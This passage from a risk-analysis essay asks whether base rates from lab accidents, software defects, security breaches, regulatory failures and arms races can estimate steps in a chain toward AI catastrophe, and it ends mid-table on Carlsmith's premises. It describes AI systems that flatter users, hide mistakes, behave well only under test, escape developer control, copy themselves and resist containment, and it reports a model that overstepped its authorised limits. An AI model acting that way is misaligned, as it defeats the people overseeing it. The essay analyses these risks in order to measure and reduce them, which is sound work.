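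If an analyst nevertheless applied the Canadian exposure rate to five AI developers for one year, treating each developer as one licence, the formula 1 − e^(−λt) would give a 29% chance of at least one incident. The average rate for Canadian private industry from 2016 to 2023, 11.5 per thousand licences, would give 6%. The rate for public health laboratories, 165.3 per thousand, would give 56%. The fact that AI developers are private companies is a poor reason to choose the industry rate, because nobody has shown that private ownership is why those laboratories report fewer incidents.

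Laboratory accident rates apply to an AI developer only if its staff handle something hazardous about as often as laboratory workers do, with similar training and inspection. The events must also be comparable, but most Canadian laboratory incidents are exposures inside the facility, whereas the chain of events leading to an AI catastrophe includes a system escaping. A pathogen also does not search for gaps in its containment, unlike a very capable AI system. AI developers sell access to their systems, so the comparison fits a model still being tested better than one already on sale.

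### Software defects

Defect density, the usual measure of software quality, is the number of defects found per thousand lines of code. It excludes defects that nobody has found, so it is not a base rate for the unnoticed defect in the AI chain. Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete* (2004) gives an industry range of 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines of delivered software. In 2013 Coverity, which sold tools for checking code, reported 0.59 defects per thousand lines in open-source projects and 0.72 in commercial ones. Coverity counted only what its own tool flagged, which leaves out mistakes the tool could not recognise, such as a correct calculation of the wrong quantity. Both sources are also too old to describe software written largely with language models.

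These figures count defects per thousand lines of code, but the AI chain requires a probability per system or per year of use. To convert one into the other, an analyst has to know how often use of the program triggers each defect. If the defects cause failures at rates r₁, r₂ and so on, the program fails at a rate of roughly r₁ + r₂ + … . The number of defects gives the number of terms in the sum but not their size. Edward Adams of IBM found in 1984 that about a third of the defects in its large programs would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. A small fraction of the defects caused most of the failures that customers noticed. A program with many defects may therefore fail less often than one with few.

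Knight and Leveson's experiment comes closer to measuring the frequency that the chain needs. Of their 27 programs, 78% had a fault that the acceptance tests missed, but only 15% failed as often as once in a thousand runs. Either figure could be the base rate for "a serious defect goes unnoticed", depending on what counts as serious.

Software defect rates may apply to the ordinary code in an AI developer's products. But a language model's behaviour comes mainly from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve a score. A training program with no coding errors can still produce a model that flatters its users or conceals its mistakes, if such behaviour raised the score. There is then no faulty line of code to find or correct. Often no specification is exact enough to settle whether an answer was wrong. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*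 adds that training typically aims at good average performance, which may not control how often rare, very harmful behaviour occurs.

A software defect rate would apply to trained models only if unwanted behaviour arose in them and went undetected in testing about as often as coding errors do, and there is no obvious reason why it should. A better measure is the share of tasks on which a model does something harmful. Developers can measure this directly by running the model, if the behaviour is common enough to appear in their tests.

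### Security breaches

Security surveys have a clear denominator because they record what happened to a sample of firms in a year. The latest large British one is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Interviewers questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, and 43% had identified a breach or attack in the previous twelve months. That figure includes attacks that failed, and for most of the affected firms the worst incident cost nothing. The rates for more specific events are much lower.

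| Event in the past year | All businesses | Large businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach or attack, including failed ones | 43% | 69% |
| Any cyber crime | 19% | 48% |
| Attack with ransomware | 1% | 7% |
| Outsiders gain access to files or networks | 1% | 3% |

The incidents in the last row are the most similar to the theft of an AI model. The 3% figure for large firms comes from a sample of 155, so it represents about five firms. The survey includes only incidents that firms noticed and were willing to report, so it would miss a theft that left no trace. DSIT suggests that small firms may report fewer incidents partly because they monitor their systems less. The survey also excludes sole traders, most public bodies and businesses with no IT or online presence, according to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*.

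Narrowing the class to technology firms changes the rate again. In the information and communication sector, 63% of businesses had identified a breach or attack. The share that had suffered a cyber crime fell from 43% to 22% in one year. DSIT thinks the sector's defences may have improved, but the latest sample included only 81 of these businesses, so chance could account for some of the fall.

These differences matter over longer periods. If five AI companies each had a 3% chance a year of an outsider gaining access, independent across companies and years, the chance of at least one intrusion in a decade would be 78%. At the 1% rate for all businesses, it would be 39%. At the 69% rate, at least one event would be practically certain, but it could be as minor as a fraudulent email that somebody deleted.

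Most attacks on ordinary firms are low-effort attempts that criminals send to thousands of targets. A leading AI developer also has to consider governments that want one particular set of files. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) examined how someone might steal a model's weights, the files that would let a thief run the model without its developer. The study identified 38 methods and assessed how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable state agencies. It is useful for deciding which defences to build, but it assesses feasibility rather than frequency and includes no count of attempts from which to calculate the annual chance of a theft.

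Public incidents do not supply the missing data. In 2023 someone with permitted access leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model, which appeared on a file-sharing network about a week after Meta released them to approved researchers. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken names, email addresses and other details of some of its customers from Mixpanel, a supplier that analysed web traffic for it. AI models carried out the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, mentioned earlier, which is closer to the loss of control in the AI chain than to theft. Adding these cases together would give a count of three unlike events, and it would leave out failed attempts and undiscovered thefts.

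The survey rate applies to an AI developer only if its attackers are about as skilled and persistent as those of the surveyed firms, and its defences are about as good. Both are likely to change, because a more capable model is more valuable to steal, and a developer that knows this will spend more on protecting it. The class that best matches the event is thefts of the most advanced models by capable states, for which there is no published count.

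### Why every rate depends on a class

The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that this difficulty affects every useful account of probability. It is most obvious for people who define probability as a frequency. The same woman may be a fifty-year-old, a smoker and a keen cyclist, and each group has a different death rate, so her probability of dying depends on which group they choose. Other definitions require a similar choice. Someone who treats probability as a share of equally possible cases has to decide how to divide up the cases, and someone who treats it as a physical tendency has to decide which features of the situation to hold fixed. A strict subjectivist can avoid the choice by accepting any consistent set of beliefs, but then the theory gives no guidance on what to believe.

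Hájek concludes that probabilities are fundamentally conditional. A breach has one probability given that the firm is large, and another given that the firm is large and a foreign state wants its files, but it has no probability independent of all such conditions. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's concession that no event has one correct reference class, so an estimate about AI can't be disqualified just because several reference classes are available.

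The choice of reference class matters to the extent that it changes the estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought the change tolerable for car insurance. In the British survey, the rate of outsider access is three times as high among large businesses as among all businesses. Among large businesses, the rate of any breach or attack is 23 times the rate of outsider access. A forecaster who argues only about which firms to compare may therefore overlook a larger source of disagreement, which is how each side defines a breach.

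A defender of decomposition can reply that the classes can be useful even if they disagree, because together they still bound the answer. Someone who puts the annual chance of an intrusion at a large AI company at one in a million has to explain why it is so far below the rate for every class of large firm in the survey. That demand is fair and rules out some extreme estimates.

The reply works best when all the known differences would change the rate in the same direction. If AI developers attracted more skilled attackers than other large firms and were no better defended, the 3% rate would be a reasonable minimum. But the leading developers probably have both better defences and more determined attackers. These differences have opposite effects on the rate, so 3% can't be treated as a minimum or a maximum until we know which effect is greater. The true rate may also lie outside the range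 of rates for all the classes, since none of them consists of firms that states have singled out.

The range also widens when an analyst multiplies the probabilities of several steps. If each of four conditional probabilities could lie anywhere from 0.03 to 0.3, the highest possible product would be 10,000 times the lowest, so four components that each look fairly well bounded may leave the overall probability almost unconstrained.

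### What a run without failures can prove

Instead of borrowing a rate from other organisations, a developer can test its own system. This avoids the choice among firms, but it sets a limit on how low a failure rate anyone can establish. Suppose a system completes n independent trials without failing. If its true chance of failure on each trial is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

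(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 trials with no failures. One failure among them would raise the bound to about 4.7/n. The 200 acceptance tests in Knight and Leveson's experiment could show, at best, that a program failed less than 1.5% of the time, so the many faults that survived them are unsurprising.

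American laboratories had 639 release reports between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, including 11 infections, none of which spread to anyone else. Adding the reports for 2018, 2023 and 2024 gives 1,320 with no onward transmission, so the same rule puts the upper bound on onward transmission at 3/1,320, or about 0.23% per report. But the bound assumes that the next release will resemble those in the record, most of which made nobody ill. Blacksell and colleagues list three escapes of the SARS virus, all in Asia in 2003 and 2004, one of which spread through the community and caused 11 cases. Three escapes are too few to give a precise rate, but enough to show that 0.23% is the wrong figure for a contagious virus.

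In 1993 two papers applied this kind of reasoning to software that lives depend on. One, by Butler and Finelli, considered aircraft systems that must fail less than about once in a billion hours. By the rule above, showing that a system meets this requirement would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for a single copy, or more than 300 years for a thousand copies running at once.

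Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by working out what a record without failures implies about future reliability. If an analyst starts with no reason to favour one failure rate over another, and the system then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another s hours is t/(t + s). A thousand hours without failure therefore justify only even odds on the next thousand. An analyst who wants better odds needs further evidence, such as a proof about the design or a long record from a very similar system. The better odds then depend mostly on that evidence, which often comes down to expert judgement.

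AI developers can run more trials than aircraft makers because a language model can answer many test questions quickly. Thirty million trials without a failure would give an upper bound of 1 in 10 million on the failure rate. If people sent the model a billion requests a day, that bound would still allow a hundred failures daily. The developer may be able to tolerate these failures and learn from each one if the harm is limited, but not if a single failure could begin a catastrophe.

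The larger difficulty is that the trials have to be representative. The rule assumes that test inputs come from the same mixture as the inputs in real use, and that the system treats them alike. The Alignment Research Center describes several ways these assumptions can fail. Users may try things that the testers never thought of, or search for harmful behaviour with more resources than the testers had. A capable system may also behave well because it suspects that it is in training. Tests that the system recognises as tests reveal almost nothing about what it would do elsewhere, however many are run.

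### Estimating failures too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center proposes to estimate the probability of a catastrophic action without observing one. Let D be a distribution of inputs, M(x) the model's response to an input x, and C a detector that returns 1 if the response is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The goal is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from D. If that probability is one in a trillion, a billion samples will almost certainly include no catastrophic response, but the network's structure may still contain evidence of how one could arise.

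In a toy case, suppose the detector flags a response only if it has 20 particular properties, and an analyst can find the network feature that produces each property. If each feature is active on one input in a hundred, multiplying the frequencies gives an estimated chance of (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, that all 20 are active. No feasible amount of sampling could measure a frequency that low.

The multiplication assumes that the features are independent, an assumption that Knight and Leveson's programs violated. If the same inputs activated all 20 features, the true probability could be as high as one in a hundred, which is Fréchet's upper limit. The Alignment Research Center's approach starts by presuming independence, and one of its methods searches for a description of the network in which the features are close to independent. The quality of the estimate then depends on whether that search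 finds the connections that matter.

A fuller version of the proposal follows the whole input distribution, D, through the network. A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. The analyst uses D to approximate the distribution of activations after the first layer, perhaps with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution that has the correct averages and correlations. The analyst then uses that approximation to calculate the distribution after the next layer, and so on through the last. If the detector is also a neural network, its layers become the last layers, and the final distribution gives the probability of catastrophe directly.

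Each approximation discards information, and a method that fits typical activations well may discard what determines the rare ones. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a feature that represents lethality. It would be very informative about catastrophic responses but almost useless for describing ordinary ones, so an analyst using a standard measure of fit would have little reason to keep it. Finding a measure that preserves such features is an open problem. Nobody yet knows how to build the detector so that it catches most catastrophic actions without also flagging useful ones.

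An imprecise estimate can still be valuable. A model that behaves well only when its situation looks like a test should be far more likely to take catastrophic action than a benign one, even if both probabilities are tiny, because it sometimes takes such action on purpose. A method that was wrong by a factor of a thousand could still distinguish the two models if the gap between their probabilities were large enough.

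In the Alignment Research Center's own experiments so far, its approach has not beaten methods based on importance sampling, which tests inputs that are more likely to cause a failure and then corrects for having chosen them. Wu and Hilton, two of its researchers, compared the methods in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They used small language models and rare but harmless outputs, whose true frequencies they could check by brute force. Importance sampling did best, but the methods that modelled the network's activations also did better than ordinary sampling.

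That is evidence that researchers can estimate some frequencies too low for ordinary tests to measure, at least in small models and for outputs that are simple to define. It does not yet provide a failure rate for a large system whose catastrophic actions might take many steps. If the method worked at that scale, researchers could calculate a frequency from the system itself instead of borrowing one, much as the asteroid estimate relies on physics. The result would still be conditional on D, which nobody knows exactly for a system in public use.

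## Whether regulatory failure and arms races have rates at all

A laboratory infection or a data breach is a definite event, even when nobody reports it. Regulatory failures and arms races are harder to count because analysts first have to decide what qualifies as one. To calculate a rate, they also need to know how many times one could have happened. Both kinds of event matter to the AI chain, in which competition between developers shortens testing at the first step and the regulator fails to act in time at the fourth.

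### Two inquiries into failed oversight

The Boeing 737 MAX entered commercial service in 2017, and crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. After an 18-month congressional investigation, the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the report's main themes, which include production pressure, faulty design assumptions, concealment, and Boeing's influence over its own oversight. Boeing cut costs to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), managers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging.

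The second case is the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, which blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig on 20 April 2010, causing a deadly explosion and one of the world's largest offshore oil spills. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), had left many critical decisions to the industry. It did not require a negative-pressure test, which checks that a sealed well stays sealed when the pressure inside it drops. Workers at Macondo ran the test but misread it. The presidential commission on the disaster considered the misreading a major contributor to the blowout, according to the passage reproduced in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011).

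The commission also found that MMS had a conflict of interest. MMS collected the government's revenue from leases and royalties, which gave it a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", according to the commission, quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. The commission also blamed corporate mismanagement and a lack of political will to oversee an industry that was moving into ever deeper water, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Halliburton, Transocean and industry practices blamed for gulf oil spill* (2011).

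### Failures without a denominator

Both inquiries began after a disaster, so they show how regulation can fail but not how often it does. Even a hundred such reports would not give a rate without the number of occasions on which regulators could have failed. If there were 200, regulators failed half the time, and if there were 10,000, they failed 1% of the time. Successes are hard to count because a regulator that makes a manufacturer correct a dangerous design also prevents the crash that would have led to an inquiry. Leaving them out makes the failure rate look too high. Inquiries also miss weak regulation that happened to do no harm, which makes the rate look too low, so an analyst does not know whether to adjust the estimate up or down.

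How many occasions there are to count depends on what the analyst means by regulatory failure. The FAA certified the 737 MAX once and got it wrong, which is one failure in one attempt. If failure instead means grounding the plane too late, regulators had two decisions to make, one after each crash. They let the plane keep flying after the first crash and grounded it after the second, so they were late once in two attempts.

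The offshore case is just as ambiguous. MMS had existed for about 28 years before the blowout, and one disaster in that time is a rate of about 3.6% a year. But its rules were no better the day before the blowout, and if the gap in the rules was itself the failure, MMS was failing in every year the gap existed. In the commission's view, a long run without a major accident had given both the industry and the government a false sense of security during those years.

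Estimating the probability of the AI chain requires data on how regulators have responded to visible failures, and two crashes of one aircraft are far too few to give a rate. A useful data set would list many emergencies in which a regulator could have intervened, including those it ended quickly, and record how long the regulator took each time.

### What aviation can count

Civil aviation keeps some of the best records of any industry. The *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association, reports 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights, or 1.32 per million. IATA's safety report for 2020 lists deficient regulatory oversight among the latent conditions (weaknesses that existed before the accident) that recur year after year.

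Someone could turn this into the share of accidents in which investigators found weak oversight. That share would still be the wrong probability, because it starts from the accidents. Bayes' rule gives the probability that starts from the oversight:

P(accident | weak oversight) = P(weak oversight | accident) · P(accident) / P(weak oversight)

The share of accidents that involved weak oversight does not by itself show whether weak oversight goes with more accidents or fewer. Suppose investigators found weak oversight in 30% of accidents (an invented figure). If 20% of all flights operated under weak oversight, the accident rate for those flights was 0.3 × 1.32 / 0.2, or about 2 per million, above the average of 1.32. If 60% of flights did, their rate was 0.66 per million, half the average.

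The share also depends on how investigators classify causes. *Exploring the Underlying Causes of Chinese Eastern Star, Korean Sewol, and Thai*, an analysis of three ferry disasters, states that "what-you-look-for" determines "what-you-find". Many investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts human errors into levels. *The Influence of Human-Organizational Factors on Falling Accidents From Historical Text Data* describes the original four, which run from unsafe acts by workers up to the influence of their organisation. None of the four covers government, and other researchers later added a level for outside factors. An analyst who used the original scheme would have found no regulatory failures because it had no category for them.

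Only 127 (63%) of the 203 airline accidents between 2019 and 2023 have a final investigation report. IATA warns that its analysts often assign contributing factors before an investigation is complete, and that new facts could change them.

Inquiries into disasters cannot count the cases that ended safely, but IATA publishes one comparison that includes every flight. Airlines on the register of its safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for other airlines. However, this does not show that auditing caused the difference. The unaudited airlines mostly fly smaller turboprops, and turboprops had about four times the accident rate of jets that year. Airlines that seek an audit may also have been safer to begin with.

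### Which class fits AI oversight

The rules for AI in late 2026 are a mixture of law and promises. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allowed the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026. Duties for high-risk uses start in December 2027 and August 2028, under an amendment described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In the United States, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

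The American federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

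Aircraft certification is a poor match for these arrangements, because an aircraft maker needs the regulator's approval before its planes can carry passengers. Offshore drilling before 2010 is closer to the American arrangement, since the industry made many critical decisions without review. But the drilling regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had the legal power to write stricter rules, and the accord gives nobody that power. Airline auditors resemble the accord's external auditor, but they check airlines against long-established standards, while AI developers have no equally settled standard for deciding whether a very capable system is safe.

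The fourth step of the chain is also poorly defined where only the accord applies, because a regulator can be late only if some official has the authority to act. Governments have other powers they might use in an emergency, so the analyst would first have to say which official would act and under which law.

The new regimes would take a long time to build their own record. If a regulator handled its first three AI emergencies in time, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. After ten successes in a row, the bound would still be 26%. These bounds assume that the emergencies are alike and the systems involved do not become harder to stop.

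### Arms races that ended in war

Political scientists have counted arms races for decades, mostly to find out whether they lead to war. Their usual unit is the militarised dispute, a confrontation between states that involves the threat or use of force. They compare disputes that followed an arms race with disputes that did not.

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, found a very large difference between the two groups. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to replicate the result for disputes among major powers from 1816 to 1970 and found hardly any difference. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tested different measures of arms races on different sets of disputes. The third row of the table gives one of her counts, which uses Diehl's measure.

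| Study | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 disputes (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the first two rows. Diehl's result, from only 13 cases, is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 54%, and Wallace's with about 63% to 94%. Most of the disagreement was about how to code arms races. Wallace measured an arms race by multiplying the two states' rates of military growth. This product can be high when only one side is arming quickly, since growth of 50% and 2% gives the same product as growth of 10% and 10%. Diehl could not reproduce Wallace's index, which Wallace never published in full.

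Wallace also split the two world wars into separate disputes between pairs of states, and these supplied most of his wars. This is like counting the three Fukushima meltdowns as three independent accidents. Sample found, however, that removing the contested pairs made little difference to her own results. If arms races had no connection with war, about 6 of her 53 arms-race disputes should have escalated, but 14 did. If the disputes were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000.

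The direction of the conditional probability also makes a large difference in Sample's figures. Arms races preceded 14 of her 31 wars, or 45%, but only 26% of the disputes that followed an arms race became wars. Someone who read only histories of wars would see arms races in nearly half of them and might easily overestimate how often arms races lead to war.

All three studies start from disputes, so their denominators leave out any arms race that never led to one. If arming sometimes deters an opponent from starting a dispute, those successes are missing, much as regulatory successes are missing from accident inquiries. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with this by identifying arms races first, whether or not a dispute followed. Their data cover pairs of rival states from 1816 to 1993, and the appendix lists 71 arms races, according to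 the documentation for peacesciencer's *Conventional Arms Races During Periods of Rivalry*. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. The economists Benmelech and Monteiro reach a milder conclusion about military spending in general, that even sharp increases deter opponents only slightly.

States may also arm because they already expect to fight. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, argued that researchers still had to work out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and colleagues tried to control for existing hostility and still found the link, but researchers can't run an experiment to settle whether it is causal.

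Whether the link is causal matters more for AI than for predicting wars. A forecaster can use Sample's 26% to estimate the chance that a dispute between two arming states will become a war, even if arming is only a symptom of hostility. An analyst who applies the figure to AI companies has to assume that racing itself causes harm, because the companies lack the territorial quarrels and military threats that set states against each other.

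The studies also did not measure testing or anything like it, so they cannot supply the probability that competition shortens testing, which the AI chain requires. Their rates are more relevant to another path to catastrophe, in which rivalry over AI between two states leads to war, but an analyst would still have to decide whether spending on AI counts as military growth.

### A race inside a model

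Without data on how competition affects AI safety, researchers have turned to models. The best known comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Several teams are trying to build a transformative AI system. Each team i has a capability cᵢ and chooses a level of safety sᵢ between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed, so the team's score is

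scoreᵢ = cᵢ − sᵢ

The team with the highest score builds the system, and the probability of avoiding disaster equals the winner's safety level. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would give it an expected value of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The leader therefore chooses the highest level of safety at which overtaking is not worthwhile:

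s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so s = Δ/e

If the lead Δ is larger than the enmity e, the leader can choose full safety. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the probability of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity raises the safety level to 0.6 and lowers the probability of disaster to 40%.

Nobody knows before the race how large the lead will be. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to a maximum μ, averaging over the possible leads gives the overall probability of disaster. A high μ means differences in capability are large compared with the speed gained by skipping safety. The results for an enmity of 1 are as follows.

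| Teams | μ = 1 | μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 23% |
| 5 | 83% | 45% |

These percentages follow from chosen inputs, so they are not base rates. Nobody has measured μ or e for the AI industry, and changing μ from 1 to 4 cuts the two-team result by about two-thirds. The model helps explain why a close race could be more dangerous than one with a clear leader, but it cannot be used to estimate how often races end badly because it uses no data from actual races.

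Other models have the same limitation. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a team that ignores safety moves s times as fast as a careful one, and s is a free parameter. If the careless team escapes detection, the careful one receives 1/(s + 1) of the benefit, which is 40% when s is 1.5 and 20% when s is 4. Models can also produce conflicting results. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that danger increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A later model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), implies that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

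*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* presents a model that separates the pressure to race into impatience, disregard for the harm a disaster would do to others, and the prize for coming first, and then applies the model to the White House accord. Estimating the size of each part is more informative than showing that the pressure exists. But the calculation relies on a simulated period of rapid AI progress, so its results are not observed frequencies.

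*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it added to a personal risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The experimenters concluded that unsafe choices depended not only on participants' tolerance for risk but also on early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. This supports the mechanism in the models. However, the frequency of unsafe choices is specific to a game whose rewards the experimenters set, and the participants were not managing a company with a board, regulators and customers.

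### What AI developers did in 2026

Developers' conduct is more direct evidence, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This closely matches the race model, in which a developer can take more safety precautions only when it is further ahead.

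Later in the year, developers slowed down several times after incidents involving their own systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press. Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

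The pauses suggest that competition does not always keep developers from slowing down. OpenAI gave up a planned release while its rivals were launching new models, and Anthropic stopped some of its training even though it had withdrawn its pledge. One possible explanation is that, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing continues indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high. If developers behave this way, a rate based on years when their systems seemed harmless would overstate how often they cut corners once the danger is obvious.

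These decisions do not give us a rate either. The denominator would be every occasion on which a developer had to choose between speed and safety, and most of those choices are made in private. A company has much more reason to announce a pause that makes it look careful than to announce that it shortened a test. A written policy is also weak evidence of conduct, as Anthropic's pause shows.

Most of the pauses also followed incidents that had already caused alarm, whereas the first step of the chain concerns testing before anything has gone wrong. The shelved release is the closest match, because internal tests found the problem before the public could use the model. To estimate a rate for the first step, an analyst would need developers' planned and actual testing times for many models, including those released without incident, and some measure of how close their competitors were. The external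 auditors under the White House accord could collect these records if the companies let them.

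## Steps for which no frequency exists

An unprecedented link is a step whose frequency nobody has observed under comparable conditions. For example, no AI system has ever overpowered a government, so external auditors could not supply a record of how often this happens. Records of how long developers test their systems are also missing, but auditors could one day provide them.

No frequency exists for the last step of the five-step chain, in which the harm becomes global and nobody can stop it. This step combines several things that have never happened, and they need separate treatment because the past is more informative about some than others.

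### Four gaps in the record

To cause harm that nobody can stop, an AI system would have to defeat people who had organised against it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that a system could far outperform the best individual workers and still lose to the best human organisations, which would have the best technology, including AI systems that work as intended. The outcome depends on both the system's abilities and the strength of the opposition, and both are changing. Coups and conquests show how often one group of people defeats another, but not how often an AI system would defeat people. Some writers compare humans facing advanced AI with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans. Carlsmith finds this comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, and they had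 no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

Another gap concerns failures that adapt to the response. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but, as Carlsmith says, it isn't trying to avoid being cleaned up, whereas an AI system that wanted to keep its power would resist efforts to contain it. Burglars, computer criminals and enemy armies also adapt, so adaptation has plenty of precedents, but there are none for an opponent that adapts better than the defenders at most of the things that matter in the contest.

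Harm has grown from local to global in epidemics and wars, but not in accidents with AI. Carlsmith stresses the large gap between an AI system causing $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and one disempowering nearly all of humanity.

Failure of recovery is the hardest of the four to study. Societies often do correct their mistakes. Carlsmith notes that the United States cut back nuclear power after well-known accidents and that people have largely refrained from human cloning. He also gives climate change as a discouraging example, since scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and governments were discussing it at the highest levels by the late 1960s, yet the problem is still growing. In all these cases, people still controlled the institutions that could correct the problem. A catastrophe would require them to have lost that control permanently,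 and we cannot tell from a finite record whether a loss is permanent. Nor can we estimate the risk of extinction by counting past human extinctions, because anyone alive to count them will find none, however likely one was.

### What a familiar label can hide

An analyst can miss these gaps by giving a step the name of something common. "Security breach" has a rate. In the British government's survey, 3% of large businesses reported that outsiders had gained access to their files or networks during the year. It would be easy to enter that figure for the step in which an AI system leaves its developer's control. But the step consists of at least three events, and the chain rule separates them:

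P(leaves control) = P(tries) · P(gets out | tries) · P(keeps operating | gets out)

The survey is relevant only to the middle term, which concerns a system breaking out, whereas the survey covers people breaking in. Its figure is also a rate per firm per year, which depends on how often criminals attack, while the formula needs the chance of success per attempt. Even if 3% were correct for the middle term, letting each of the other two terms range from 0.001 to 1 would put the product anywhere from 3 in 100 million to 3 in 100.

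The last term matters because a system that gets out might still need, among other things, computing power, money, secrecy, and either human labour or automated machinery, as Carlsmith notes. A developer could quickly shut down a system it caught clumsily trying to obtain money, but would have much more trouble with one that had copied itself to an unknown number of computers. Burglary rates are no guide to this part of the step, because a burglar who gets into a building doesn't need a new building to survive in.

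"Trillion-dollar disaster" is another misleading label. Carlsmith cites estimates that Chernobyl cost about $770 billion and that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. Disasters on this scale have happened, but none began with an AI system seeking power.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and now works at Anthropic, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*. The report divides one path to catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability, conditional on the premises before it. The path begins with systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what gaining power over people would allow them to do. Carlsmith worries that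 such a system would have a reason to seek power whatever its goal, because power helps with most goals.

| Premise, for the period to 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Frequencies that could inform it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | None directly, though forecasters can extend trends in AI progress |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | How often firms develop a technology that customers will pay for |
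| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | How often tests find unwanted behaviour in existing models |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | How often existing models overstep their instructions, but only at a small scale |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | None |
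| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None possible |

The product is the probability of the whole path:

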